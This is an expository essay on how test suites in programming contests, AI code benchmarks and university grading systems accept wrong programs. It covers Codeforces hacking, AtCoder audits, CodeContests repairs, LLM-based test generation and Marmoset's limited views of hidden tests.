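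The dataset contains 288,617 successful hacks for 5,578 problems. Codeforces abbreviates long inputs when it shares data, so Hort and Moonen had to drop 104,765 hacks that they couldn't reproduce. The dropped hacks had the longest inputs, so the published dataset probably has too few hacks against slow programs. Codeforces also bars automated collection of submissions, so Hort and Moonen matched the hacks with an older collection of code and recovered only 2,196 of the broken programs. The paper calls wrong programs that pass the tests false negatives instead of false positives.

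Hacks cluster on problems with low difficulty ratings. Hort and Moonen suggest that Codeforces may have more easy problems, or that the weaker contestants who solve them write more breakable programs. The rules probably contribute too. To hack during a regular round, a contestant must have solved the problem, and so must somebody else in the room. On the hardest problems, a room may contain one such person or none. After a recent round, one contestant reported that many people nearby had passed the system tests on a hard problem using algorithms that were too slow in theory, and that nobody had tried to hack them.

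The number of successful hacks is a poor measure of how good a problem's tests were, because many hacks can mean the pretests were weak, while none can mean either that the tests were thorough or that nobody looked for bugs.

### What reading the code adds

A hacker needs to break just one program and can read its code, while the jury has to write tests that work against programs nobody has written yet. Random inputs almost never break the function `no_ties` from the first section, but a rival who reads the line `if a > b and a > c` only has to try an input where a equals b.

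Australian trainers have turned this skill into an exercise, the codebreaker, for students preparing for the IOI. *Breaking the Routine* (Burton, 2008) describes how staff write about 15 programs with deliberate errors and give students about two hours to break them. A successful input earns 10 points, a valid input that the program handles correctly loses 1, and an invalid input loses 2, so a valid attempt raises the expected score if its chance of success is above 1 in 11. Some students run test after test, while others read the code to find the flaw in its logic. Burton likes to include one or two programs that random inputs rarely break but that are easy to break for someone who understands the mathematics of the mistake. Careful, slow workers do well, so the winners are often not the students who win ordinary contests.

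Problem F of Codeforces Round 891, a Division 3 round held in August 2023, contained this kind of mistake. The input was a list of whole numbers and a series of queries, each with two numbers x and y. For each query, a program had to count the pairs in the list whose sum is x and whose product is y. The two numbers in such a pair are the solutions of t² − xt + y = 0, so a program can find them with the quadratic formula and count how often they occur in the list. But it must also check that x² − 4y is a perfect square, because otherwise no whole numbers fit.

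For the list 1, 3 and the query x = 4, y = 2, x² − 4y is 8. A program that rounds the square root of 8 down to 2 gets the solutions (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3. Both are in the list, so the program reports one pair. The correct answer is zero, because 1 × 3 is 3, not 2.

In the comments on the round's announcement (Pa_sha, 2023), a contestant wrote that their program had passed without this check, and that they had then hacked it themselves. Another argued that two million random tests might not have exposed the mistake. On a random query, the faulty program computes two numbers that are almost never both in the list, so it prints zero, which is correct even though the program lacks the check. Anyone who notices the missing check needs only a minute to write an input that makes the program fail.

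A contestant who replied to qwexd's guide named two of the weak spots that recur in every round, square roots and hash tables. The usual format for decimal numbers stores 10<sup>18</sup> − 1 as 10<sup>18</sup>, so a program that takes the square root of the smaller number and rounds down gets 1,000,000,000 instead of 999,999,999.

A hash table sorts items into buckets so that a program can find them quickly. If its rule for choosing buckets is fixed and public, a hacker can pick items that all land in one bucket. With 200,000 items, the program may then need about 20 billion comparisons. As in text search, randomizing the rule on each run prevents this.

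During a round, Codeforces tries to make hackers read their rivals' code by showing it as an image and forbidding text recognition or any other automatic way to extract it. Contestants may still retype a program by hand and run it. Open hacking doesn't have these limits, so hackers can sort programs by running time and try the slowest first, as qwexd advises, or search for a known weakness.

adamant (2024), in *Automated hacking in prolonged hacking phase*, complained about one contestant with 51 successful and 23 failed hacks in a single round, several of them within a minute. The contestant appeared to be using a tool to find programs that relied on standard hash tables and send them the same kind of input in bulk. For adamant, hacks should expose slow algorithms, not obscure properties of a programming language. A wrong program is wrong either way, but a hundred copies of one library weakness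 teach the jury little about its problem. Language models have since taken up the targeted form of the work too, in systems such as *CodeHacker* (2026).

### Weak pretests or strong ones

Contestants disagree about how much the pretests should cover. Mirzayanov's original design deliberately left obvious gaps in them so that hackers had something to find. Um_nik (2024), in *Hacking (as a CF feature) does not fit modern competitive programming*, reported that practice had changed. While Um_nik was preparing a Division 2 round, its coordinator said that pretests should equal the system tests for every problem. Um_nik inferred that this was now Codeforces policy and found it odd that the site hadn't announced it. One conversation with one coordinator is thin evidence for a policy, but several contestants who replied had also noticed that pretests had become much stronger.

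Um_nik guesses, based on what they call "exactly zero research", that 99% of hacks during rounds happen when the problem setters fail to break a popular wrong solution. Each room then has about 15 programs with the same bug, and the first contestant to find it collects about 1,500 points. That is as much as the third problem in a round is worth, and the contestant gets it because of the room they were in.

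One frequent hacker replied that this didn't match their experience. Most of their recent hacks had hit messy, patched-together programs or ones that were plainly too slow. An easy problem may have only four to six pretests, perhaps only one of them at the maximum size, so a slow program can pass. *Codehacks* doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it doesn't report hacks during rounds separately from hacks in the open phase.

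djm03178, the contestant whose hacks adamant had complained about, also proposed abolishing hacks during rounds, despite loving the idea of hacking. A contestant who makes a mistake needs luck to be hacked in time to fix it. Text recognition has become so good that the ban on it now handicaps only the honest. People who sell or share solutions during a round copy them from the rooms, so the site sometimes suspects the original author of leaking them. djm03178 would instead follow every rated round with one to three hours of open hacking.

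Defenders of weak pretests argue that they make contestants check their own work. Several contestants miss the days when passing the pretests proved little, because they had to convince themselves that a program was correct before submitting it. If the pretests are as thorough as the system tests, contestants can submit a half-checked program and use the judge to find the mistake, losing 50 points per attempt.

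TopCoder contestants had a similar argument about the sample cases in problem statements. One contestant estimated that 70% of submissions to an easy problem had failed in a match, and blamed the samples, saying that two of the five were trivial and the other three random, so passing them gave a false sense of security. The contestant also found that in four of the last ten matches, fewer than 40% of submissions to the top division's easiest problem were correct, whereas the share had never been below 50% in a run of matches from the summer before. Another contestant answered that someone who keeps making silly mistakes may not be a good coder, and that contests without penalties encourage people to submit programs they haven't even compiled. A TopCoder problem author said the low success rates had surprised the problem authors too.

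Weak pretests reward careful checking, but they also reward contestants who happen to share a room with a careless rival. Two contestants with the same bug can finish 790 points apart because a rival read only one of their programs. Strong pretests remove most of this luck. Open hacking after the contest can still find cases the jury missed, though by then nobody can repair a program.

### Illegal inputs in Round 891

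Hacks add tests in a hurry, and the jury's own tests can also be wrong. In problem F of Round 891, the statement guaranteed that x and y were never zero. On the day of the round, yangster67 (2023) reported in *Division 3 Problem F Test case 7* that the seventh test contained many queries with x = 0, and that one of them had made the author's program fail, along with many others. A program that relied on the guarantee got a wrong-answer verdict because of an invalid input.

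The organisers fixed the tests and rejudged the submissions during open hacking. In a thread opened by I_am_Polish_Girl, a contestant explained that the organisers had also cancelled hacks with x = 0. Codeforces automatically checks every hack against the problem's limits, so the check for this problem must have let zeros through too. In a regular round, such a hack would have earned the hacker 100 points and invalidated someone else's correct solution.

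Pa_sha wrote that the error had affected only a few people, whose solutions now passed. The contestant in the thread checked this against about 40 submissions that had failed on test 7. Only about 6 had failed solely because of the illegal queries, and the rest had also answered legal ones incorrectly. This small, informal sample suggests that the defective test mostly rejected programs that were wrong anyway, which makes the few unfair rejections hard to notice.

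Codeforces also has to compare the result of a hack with a correct answer, which it takes from the problem setters' solution. If that solution is wrong, a hack alone can't reveal the error. At best, the setters' programs disagree with each other on the new input, the site reports a failure, and a person has to resolve the disagreement.

### What becomes of a successful hack

TopCoder adds every successful challenge to the system tests for that match. Under Codeforces's formal rules, a hack made during a round is added only to the victim's own pretests, while according to qwexd's guide, the site reruns all submissions on the tests added during hacking.

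MikeMirzayanov later added a stage called uphacking. For a week after almost any contest, participants from the top division may hack any solution from it. The site automatically adds each successful input to the problem's tests and uses it to judge all later submissions. The contest results don't change, so wrong programs that survived the system tests keep their points. Only programs that people submitted for practice after the round get the verdict "hacked". Mirzayanov limited uphacking to the top division because he feared that others would flood the site with pointless tests, for instance by hacking programs written with deliberate mistakes.

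Successful hacks don't always become permanent tests. One contestant found that inputs from uphacking had been added after Round 855 but those from the open hacking phase had not, and that in Round 859 even an uphack seemed to be missing. *Test cases for problem D in the last contest* (21.0, 2024) describes a similar gap after Educational Round 173. Someone had hacked a program in the open phase, but Codeforces accepted the same code when 21.0 submitted it after the final standings came out.

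## AtCoder and CodeContests: accepted solutions that turned out to be wrong

A hacker had tried to break the program that Codeforces accepted after Educational Round 173. Most accepted programs never face such an attempt, because most sites have no hacking and nobody has a reason to look at an accepted program again. In *Who Judges the Judge*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2023) re-examined 541,552 solutions to 939 problems on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. All of them had passed AtCoder's own tests.

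### Half a million programs and a majority vote

*TrickyBugs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper by the same group, explains the method. For each problem, the group wrote a small program by hand that generates random inputs within the limits of the problem statement, drawing every number uniformly from its allowed range. They made 100 inputs per problem.

They also needed the correct outputs but had no reference solutions, so they ran every accepted program for a problem on the same input and took the most common output as correct. If 99 programs print "yes" and one prints "no", the program that prints "no" is probably wrong. This works only if each input has a single correct output, so they dropped 48 problems that allow several.

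A majority vote among programs gives the wrong output when most of them make the same mistake, so Liu and colleagues measured how lopsided the votes were on the inputs that exposed a wrong program. More than 95% of the programs gave the same output on 90% of those inputs for C++, 83% for Java and 80% for Python. The researchers checked the remaining inputs by hand.

They found 3,440 false positives, spread across 43.4% of the problems. The dataset's first release, *TrickyBugs* (2023), uses "bug" to mean a false positive solution, so each of the 3,440 is one wrong program. Together they make up about one in 157 of the accepted solutions.

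The two percentages are compatible because a problem had 577 accepted solutions on average. If the wrong programs had been scattered at random among all accepted solutions, about 97% of the problems would have contained at least one. Instead they were concentrated, with eight or nine per affected problem. The 43.4% also depends on how many solutions there are to check, since a popular problem has more chances to collect a wrong one. The 0.6% is the relevant number for a contestant who wonders whether a given accepted program is correct, but the 43.4% is more sobering for a jury, because it means that nearly half of the test sets accepted at least one wrong program.

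Both numbers later fell slightly. Some of the C++ programs read variables before giving them a value, so their output could depend on the compiler settings. After Liu and colleagues changed those settings and removed such programs, 3,043 wrong programs remained in 324 of the original 939 problems, or about a third.

Other considerations suggest that the true numbers are higher, so the 0.6% is best read as a minimum. Random inputs would almost never expose a bug like the one in `no_ties`. Liu and colleagues argue that 100 inputs per problem were enough for their method, because the count of wrong programs stopped rising at around the 95th. But that leaves only about five inputs as evidence that the count had levelled off, and even a long plateau would show only that more inputs of the same kind find nothing new.

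### Full coverage, wrong program

AtCoder's tests were very good by software testers' standard measures, which can be applied without knowing which bugs the tests miss. The problems where wrong programs were accepted had 28 tests each on average, and the tests exercised those programs thoroughly.

A program that AtCoder accepted shows how this can happen. It comes from *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (2024), by the same group. The input is three whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the task is to decide whether they are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. Slightly rewritten, the program is:

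```python
a, b, c = map(int, input().split())
if a + b + c == 17:
    print("YES")
else:
    print("NO")
```

The program passes the tests (5, 7, 7) and (5, 6, 7), where the correct answer is NO, and (5, 5, 7) and (7, 5, 5), where it is YES. It fails on (5, 4, 8), which also adds up to 17.

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. Here (5, 5, 7) runs the line that prints YES and (5, 7, 7) runs the line that prints NO, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur at least once. The only decision, the `if`, is true in one test and false in the other, so branch coverage is also 100%. The two measures can differ when an `if` has no `else`, because a single test that enters the `if` can run every line without covering the case where the program skips it.

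Mutation score is more demanding. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and calls them mutants. The score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Five plausible mutants of the condition `a + b + c == 17` give this result:

| Changed condition | A test that it fails |
|---|---|
| `!= 17` | (5, 5, 7) |
| `== 16` | (5, 5, 7) |
| `== 18` | (5, 5, 7) |
| `>= 17` | (5, 7, 7) |
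| `<= 17` | none |

Four of the five mutants fail, so the score is 80%. The fifth survives because no test has a sum below 17. Adding (5, 5, 5), where the answer is NO, raises the score to 100%, but the original program also passes this test and is still wrong.

*Who Judges the Judge* reports that 88.2% of the false positives had full line coverage, 78.9% had full branch coverage and 32.5% had a perfect mutation score. The example suggests why the scores were so high. Coverage measures how much of the contestant's code the tests run, so it can't reveal that the code never compares the individual numbers with 5 and 7. The mutation score measures how many slightly altered versions of the contestant's program the tests detect, and a correct program may not be among those versions.

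Mutation score seems to flag wrong solutions better than coverage does, since two thirds of the false positives had at least one surviving mutant. But many correct programs have surviving mutants too. In the correct function `largest` from the first section, changing `if b > best` to `if b >= best` makes no difference on any input, so no test can catch that mutant. Unless we know how often correct AtCoder solutions get imperfect scores, an imperfect score is only weak evidence that a solution is wrong.

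In about 12% of the false positives, some line of the program never ran during any official test. An online judge could easily use coverage to find such lines in accepted programs, although many of them will be harmless leftover code.

### AlphaCode and the problems it seemed to solve

The same kind of test set became the standard measure for AI systems that write programs. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, described a DeepMind system that generates huge numbers of candidate programs for a contest problem and submits at most ten. To train and measure it, they built a dataset called CodeContests, mostly from Codeforces problems, which also contains the AtCoder submissions that Liu and colleagues re-tested. Codeforces doesn't display test cases longer than about 400 characters, so the tests they could collect lacked large inputs.

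They then checked whether programs that passed the tests were correct, in their own dataset and in two earlier ones, APPS and HumanEval. For each dataset, they randomly chose 50 problems for which one of their smaller models had written at least one program that passed every test, and read one such program per problem.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Correct but too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
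| APPS | 21 | 60% | 10% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, collected tests only | 12 | 62% | 26% |
| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 4% | 42% |

A false-positive rate of 62% is about a hundred times the rate on AtCoder. The missing large inputs explain part of the gap, and Liu's random inputs surely missed some wrong programs. But the two rates also come from very different sets of programs, and the rate depends on how many of the submissions are correct. Suppose a test set accepts one of every 1,000 wrong programs. If half of all submissions are correct, only about one accepted program in 1,000 is wrong. If a model writes one correct program for every 10,000 attempts, the same tests accept roughly ten wrong programs for each correct one, so about 91% of the accepted programs are wrong.

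Li and colleagues generated up to a million programs per problem for CodeContests, 10,000 for APPS and 200 for HumanEval, and they note that drawing fewer samples tends to lower the false-positive rate. The rate therefore depends on the number of samples as well as the tests. Tests that are adequate for human contestants, who mostly submit programs they believe are correct, can be nearly worthless against a system that makes a million guesses.

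To repair CodeContests, they made new inputs by increasing or decreasing numbers, flipping bits, and swapping or replacing characters in existing ones. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 printed the same output. They stopped when a problem had 200 new tests or had used 10 hours of processor time. In the evaluation sets, they also removed problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose correct outputs were all the same. A program that always prints YES, like `constant` in the first section, could have passed a problem whose correct outputs were all the same.

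The share of wrong programs fell from 62% to 4%, or two programs out of 50. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, but the improvement is far too large to be luck. Another 21 of the 50 programs were correct but too slow, so a proper judge would still have rejected the solutions to 46% of the problems counted as solved.

The slow programs probably survived because altering an input changes its contents but mostly not its length. An altered list of ten numbers still has about ten numbers, and even a very slow program can process that instantly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the tests for many problems in the dataset still accept slow solutions. The claim that the best model solved 34.2% of the held-out problems depends on these tests, but AlphaCode's best-known result, an average rank in the top 54.3% of contestants, comes from simulated contests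 on Codeforces itself.

The rule that 30 solutions must agree can discard useful test inputs. Some accepted solutions are wrong, as some of AtCoder's were. If one of the 30 is wrong, an input that exposes its bug makes the solutions disagree, so that input is thrown out.

### Rebuilt tests and illegal inputs

Altering inputs blindly also produces inputs that break the rules of the problem. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task that asks for a list of items in an order that respects their dependencies. The statement promises that the dependencies never form a loop. Changing one number at random may make items 3 and 5 depend on each other, so that no correct output exists. A correct program may then crash or never stop, and the 30 solutions may still agree by accident on a meaningless output, which becomes the "correct" answer.

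In one paper's comparison, only 67.1% of the tests in CodeContests were valid. The paper lists invalid tests as a main cause of wrong verdicts. An input that breaks the problem's stated constraints can fail a correct program that relied on them, or pass a wrong program that happens to match the meaningless expected output.

Their replacement uses two language-model agents. One writes a generator, a program that produces inputs, along with about 20 commands that run it to create small, large and awkward cases. The generator can produce inputs too long for a model to write out directly, such as a network with a million points, so the rebuilt tests include the large inputs that catch slow programs. The other agent writes a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys every limit in the problem statement. If an input fails, the validator's error message goes back to the first agent,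 which corrects the generator. A known correct solution is then run on the inputs to produce the expected outputs.

Wang and colleagues discarded 1,920 unsuitable problems and rebuilt the tests for the other 11,690. They evaluated the old and new tests on 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts. The new tests were clearly more accurate, mainly because they rejected far fewer correct programs. Twice as many problems were usable at the same accuracy thresholds. They also trained a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for programs that passed the tests, and got clearly better results with the new tests than with the old ones.

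Wang and colleagues claim that 100% of the tests in the new dataset are valid, but this means that every input passes a validator written by a language model. They test each validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which reveals one that is too strict. A validator that misses a limit still accepts the samples, and they concede that a small number of invalid tests get through for this reason. Human problem setters make the same mistake, as with the zeros in Codeforces Round 891 and a faulty test in Problem J of the 2007 ICPC World Finals.

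*AutoCode* (2025) describes a similar system in which each part prevents one kind of error. The validator filters out malformed inputs that could make correct programs fail, and the generator produces varied inputs so that wrong programs don't pass. The paper treats the second kind of error as more important because the tests are meant to reward models in training. That makes sense, since rewarding a wrong program teaches the model to write more like it. In a contest, though, someone whose correct program is rejected loses credit for a problem they solved.

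This work usually judges correctness by the contest site's original verdict, so a rebuilt test that correctly rejects a wrong program is counted as mistaken if the site had accepted that program. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* that the procedure used to build CodeContests-O, another rebuilt dataset, goes further. When a new test rejects a program that the site had accepted, the procedure assumes the test is at fault and repairs it.

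### Language models as hackers

Other systems attack one program at a time, as Codeforces hackers do. *CodeHacker*, the most elaborate example, starts by testing its own validator and checker. An agent tries to make the validator accept an illegal input and reject a legal but unusual one, such as a list with a single element. It then tries to make the checker accept a wrong output and reject a correct but unexpected one. Each success leads to a repair. People had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly hard problems whose answers are difficult to check.

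The agent reads the target program only after that. It runs the program on small inputs to check for a suspected bug, or calculates how many steps the worst case would take. It then writes a generator for an input that should break the program. The expected output comes from the reference solution, so a model's wrong answer can't make a correct program fail.

One of *CodeHacker*'s tools breaks programs that compare texts only by their hashes, the shortcut Forišek worried about in text search. It generates many random texts and looks for two with the same hash. If the hash has a billion possible values, about 37,000 texts give an even chance of a match. For some common hash functions, *CodeHacker* constructs a matching pair directly with a method from number theory.

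A search of CodeContests+ found about 6,000 cases where the rebuilt tests gave a different result from a program's known verdict, so the tests still had gaps. Experts inspected a random sample of 600 of the resulting hacks and found that all were legal and broke the programs they targeted.

Hacking programs one at a time is expensive. *Beyond Problem Solving* tested models on submissions to the Universal Online Judge (UOJ) that human users had already shown to be wrong. Given one attempt, even the strongest models missed the error in more than half of them. With many attempts they found over 90% of the errors, at a cost the paper describes as too high for routine use. Xie and colleagues cite its estimate that routine use would cost $100,000 a year. The best models also found errors that the judge's tests had missed, in more than 5% of the full-score submissions to about 30 problems.

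The newest work also finds accepted programs that are too slow. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), an agent called ARBITER looks for inputs that break programs that scored 100 on the official tests of USACO, the American olympiad in informatics. One solution to a problem about cows playing rock, paper, scissors grouped the cows with identical strategies, then ran a loop for each group whose length was the square of the group's size. No group in the official tests was large enough to make this slow. ARBITER gave all 200,000 cows the same strategy, so the loop had to run 40 billion times. When the input was replayed on a judge, the program exceeded the time limit. ARBITER also made another full-score program print a wrong answer.

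A hacker usually relies on a correct program for comparison, but a tool called TrickCatcher doesn't need one. It produces variants of the suspect program and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. Liu (2025) reports that on 366 human and 151 AI-written programs with hidden bugs, its recall (the share of bugs it found) was 1.8 times that of the best earlier tools, and its precision (the share of its alarms that were right) was 2.65 times theirs. A jury can't work out from these ratios alone how many false alarms it would have to sort through.

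### AtCoder, audited again

Xie and colleagues have an agent write one set of tests per problem, so they don't pay for every submission. The agent sees the problem statement and one correct solution, but not the programs to be tested, and writes up to 50 inputs. They chose 106 AtCoder problems of medium difficulty and took up to 200 accepted C++ programs for each, 20,375 in total. Five coding agents from different makers each wrote tests for all 106 problems.

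They took the majority output of eight accepted solutions as correct. A model wrote validators from the problem statements alone, and a validator had to approve each input that showed a program was wrong. Before use, each validator had to accept all of AtCoder's official inputs and reject an empty one.

OpenAI's agent Codex first flagged 729 programs whose failure the researchers could reproduce. They withdrew 125 of these flags because the program's output matched that of a larger pool of accepted programs, and 15 more because the failure was due to rounding. That left 589 wrong programs, 2.9% of the sample, spread over 74 of the 106 problems. All five agents together found 906 wrong programs, or 4.4%.

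These rates are five to seven times the 0.6% that Liu and colleagues found. The samples differ, since Xie and colleagues looked only at middling problems and at C++. The language isn't the reason, because among Liu's C++ programs the rate was also 0.6%. Much of the gap probably comes from the inputs. Some of the fatal ones are almost comically small:

- For a task about repeated pieces of text, an accepted program answers 0 on the text "aa". The correct answer is 1.
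- On an input consisting only of the number 3, another accepted program prints 3 instead of 2.
- On the three numbers 3, 2 and 2, a third program writes past the end of its table and crashes. The correct answer is 8.

A generator that draws numbers uniformly from a large range will almost never produce a 3, and a text of random length will almost never be "aa". A language model roughly classified the errors, and the most common type was a missing special case. A second model agreed with less than half of the labels, so the ranking of error types is unreliable.

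Xie and colleagues withdrew 125 flags because of the larger pool, and 123 of them concerned a single problem. The "correct" outputs for that problem had come from eight accepted solutions, which turned out to disagree with most of the others. Relying on those eight would have meant flagging 123 programs without good grounds. On another problem, a checking program written by a model misread the statement in the same way as the programs it was checking. A brute-force search exposed the mistake.

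Illegal inputs would have caused far more errors. Across the five agents, Xie and colleagues kept 906 programs and dropped 1,094 because every input that had broken them was illegal. Only 0.08% to 3.8% of the inputs were illegal, depending on the agent, but a single one can make hundreds of correct programs look wrong, because correct programs can behave differently on inputs the problem doesn't allow. Some of the 1,094 may have real bugs, but nobody looked for legal inputs that would show them.

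The official tests still did better on programs that AtCoder had rejected, catching 93.6% of the errors that didn't involve running time, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' tests and 82.7% for random inputs. Codex's tests missed 1,136 programs that the official tests caught. An agent's tests are therefore a useful addition to a jury's tests but not a good replacement for them.

For problems whose official tests nobody outside can read, Xie and colleagues compared several ways of writing substitutes. They took 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026, too recent for the agent to have met them in training. Language models had written 63 programs for these problems that passed the visible tests but were wrong. The table gives the average share of these programs that 50 inputs caught:

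| Who or what writes the inputs | Wrong programs caught |
|---|---|
| Coding agent | 95% |
| The CodeContests+ method | 81% |
| The CodeContests method of altering old inputs | 51% |
| Random generator | 45% |

The AlphaCode method did worse here than it could have, because it had only the sample tests to alter. The percentages also cover only the wrong programs that at least one method caught, so nobody knows how many all of them missed. With 63 programs, the agent's lead over the CodeContests+ method could plausibly be anything from 3 to 33 percentage points.

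Xie and colleagues also note that their procedure needs several independent solutions that people already trust, a problem statement precise enough to turn into a validator, and outputs that a computer can compare exactly. Old contest problems have all three, but many programming tasks come with a written description and no accepted solution.

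## Marmoset at the University of Maryland: limited looks at the hidden tests

Students in many programming courses used to learn even less from hidden tests than a contestant learns from a verdict. *The Marmoset Project*, the University of Maryland's page on its grading system, explains that students usually left their programs in an electronic drop box. After the deadline, a teaching assistant ran the programs on secret tests, some of which the staff might not have written when students submitted. Grades came back one or two weeks later, too late for a student who had misread the assignment to correct the mistake.

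Marmoset lets students see part of the hidden results before the deadline, but only a few times a day. A Maryland group that included Jaime Spacco and William Pugh built it, and the university first used it in autumn 2004. In one autumn term around 2011, it handled 74,000 submissions from 1,700 students in 27 courses.

### Four classes of tests

In *Experiences with Marmoset* (2006), Spacco, Padua-Perez and colleagues describe four classes of tests, which differ in who writes them and when the student learns the results.

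| Class | Who writes the tests | Can the student read them? | When the student learns the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student tests | The student | Yes | Within minutes |
| Public tests | The instructor | Yes | Within minutes |
| Release tests | The instructor | No | Before the deadline, in part and a few times a day |
| Secret tests | The instructor | No | After the deadline |

Public tests are visible to students, while release and secret tests are hidden. Using secret tests as well as release tests gives students a reason to keep checking a program after it has passed every test whose results they can request.

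### What a token buys

When a student submits a program, Marmoset compiles it and runs the tests. Within minutes, the student can see the results of the student and public tests. These results are rarely surprising, because the student could have run the same tests at home. If they differ from those at home, the program probably depends on something specific to the student's computer.

A student whose program passes all the public tests may use a release token to see how it did on the release tests. In Maryland's example, an assignment about poker hands, the student learns that the program passed 7 of the 12 release tests and that the first two of the 5 it failed are "full_house" and "4_of_a_kind". The cards in those tests, the expected outputs and the names of the other three failed tests stay hidden.

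How much this helps depends on the test names. If a course set the largest-of-three task from the first section and used (5, 5, 2) as a release test, the student who wrote `no_ties` would spot the bug at once from the name "tie" but learn very little from "test4".

In the standard configuration, a student has three tokens, and each comes back 24 hours after it is used. Maryland's instructors advise students who fail a release test to write their own test that reproduces the failure before fixing the code, so that they have some confidence in the repair before they use another token. Spacco and Pugh (2006), in *Helping Students Appreciate Test-Driven Development (TDD)*, observed that without a proper incentive, many students add tests only after they finish the program. Limited tokens give students a reason to write tests sooner, because they can run their own tests as often as they like without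 using a token.

Protecting the instructor's tests was only part of the tokens' purpose. In his thesis, *Marmoset*, Spacco (2006) wrote that they also encourage students to start early and think critically about their work. A student who starts a week ahead gets many more looks at the hidden tests than one who starts the night before.

### How many looks a week allows

The University of Waterloo also uses Marmoset. In winter 2018, students in its course CS 240E had three tokens for each assignment question, according to the course's *Marmoset* page. Once a student had used any, one token came back every 12 hours until there were three again. Over a week, a student who spends every token immediately gets at most 3 + 14 = 17 looks per question, or 16 if the deadline falls exactly at the end of the week, when the last token arrives.

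Other courses have used different numbers. In autumn 2025, the University of Waterloo's *Using Marmoset to submit assignments*, for CS 145, stated that each token returns 12 hours after it is used, so three can return at once. In Waterloo's *CS 146*, one token returned every 24 hours. The table applies the same count to all four rules and adds a student who starts 20 hours before the deadline.

| Rule | Most looks in a week | Starting 20 hours before the deadline |
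|---|---|---|
| Maryland: each token returns after 24 hours | 3 + 3 × 7 = 24 | 3 |
| CS 240E: one token returns every 12 hours | 3 + 14 = 17 | 4 |
| CS 146: one token returns every 24 hours | 3 + 7 = 10 | 3 |
| CS 145: each token returns after 12 hours | 3 + 3 × 14 = 45 | 6 |

Waterloo may have described the same behaviour in two ways, since Marmoset's standard design returns each token separately. If so, CS 240E students could also have had 45 looks at the hidden tests. Hardly anyone would get that many, because it means using three tokens at a time, twice a day, for a week.

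A course can also hand out more tokens at the start, as both CS 240E and CS 146 allowed for early assignments. With five starting tokens, the CS 240E rule would give 5 + 14 = 19 looks. Instructors can also change when a student may spend a token and how much each look reveals. In CS 240E and CS 145, a look at a failing program shows the first failed test and one more. The message for a failed test gives its name and whether the program printed a wrong output, crashed, or used too much time or memory.

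### Looks are not the same as tries

The number of tries matters because a wrong program can pass by luck. As in the olympiad example, a program that guesses has a 1/32 chance of passing a group of five yes-or-no tests. If the best score counts, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (31/32)<sup>n</sup>. That is about 9% for three tries, 42% for 17 and 47% for 20.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent, which is true if the program makes new random guesses on each run. Resubmitting a program that always gives the same answers doesn't raise the chance of passing. Revised programs aren't independent tries either. The new version may repeat a misunderstanding, which lowers its chance of passing, or the student may have learned from the first failure, which raises it.

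Looking at the results can make guessing far more effective. Suppose each of the five tests covers a different kind of input, and the student can tell which kind from the test's name. The student submits a program that guesses yes or no for each kind instead of computing the answer. Each look reveals up to two wrong guesses, which the student reverses. Three looks are enough to correct all five guesses and pass every test, even if all the guesses were wrong at first. Three independent tries would pass all five tests only 9% of the time.

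Waterloo's tokens limit only this second kind of guessing. Marmoset runs the release tests on every submission, whether or not the student spends a token, and the best submission counts. According to the CS 145 page, students don't need tokens to get credit. So a student could submit the guessing program 20 times without looking at any results and have a 47% chance of full marks for the group. Resubmitting carries no penalty, and the course pages tell students that only their conscience stops them from flooding the server.

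An instructor who worries about luck therefore needs to limit submissions, impose a penalty as one University of British Columbia course does, or use larger groups of tests.

### Ways around the tokens

A student could also use the looks to read the hidden tests, with the trick from the first section of making the type of failure depend on the size of a hidden number. The program must behave normally on the public tests. With three types of failure (wrong output, crash or timeout), 13 looks can identify a number between one and a million, instead of the 20 needed with two. Under the CS 240E rule, 13 looks take at least five days, but five students who pool three looks each could do it in an afternoon, because each student has their own tokens. Waterloo tells students not to guess what a failed test contains, and not to ask about tests or speculate about them on the course forum.

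A careless setup can reveal much more in one look. The University of Waterloo's guide for course staff, also titled *Marmoset*, warns that students will see anything a test script prints unless the script discards it. If the script passes along everything the student's program prints, the student can see the hidden input by having the program print it. For project settings, Waterloo advises sending students the full output and using the test scripts to control what it contains, so secrecy depends on how carefully each instructor writes the scripts.

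The same staff guide says that Waterloo's servers run student programs under the course's account. It tells instructors to either keep sensitive information out of that account or isolate the student's program. However, one of the two ways to set up a project stores the test scripts in that account. Maryland ran Java programs under restrictions like those of a contest judge, partly to protect the tests.

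### Finding wrong tests before the deadline

On an online judge, secrecy can hide a faulty test for years. Instructors using Marmoset find faulty tests sooner because they see every student's hidden test results from the first submission. If nearly everyone fails one test, the material may be hard or the lectures may not have reached it yet, but the assignment may also be unclear or the test wrong, and the staff still have time to correct either.

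They needed that time more often than they had expected. One instructor in the Maryland report had assumed that the tests would be final once students had the assignment, but the staff often had to change them. They added a procedure to Marmoset for checking new versions before students could use them. Another instructor found it hardest to write tests that accept every valid solution, not just the instructor's own. Having the teaching assistants do the assignment first helped greatly. At Waterloo, students can't submit until the staff's own solutions pass the tests, though the solutions and tests can still share a mistake.

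Some errors appear only sometimes, for instance when parts of a program run at the same time and finish in a different order. When its servers are idle, Marmoset retests old submissions and flags any whose results change.

Release tests also changed how instructors wrote assignments. Before Marmoset, instructors tried to include every detail a student might need. Afterwards they could leave some out, because students could check their interpretation against the release tests. The instructors disagreed about whether this was an improvement. One argument in its favour was that real users also give vague instructions and then complain. But leaving out details makes the hidden tests part of the instructions, and a student may have to use a token to find out what the assignment means.

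### Did students start earlier?

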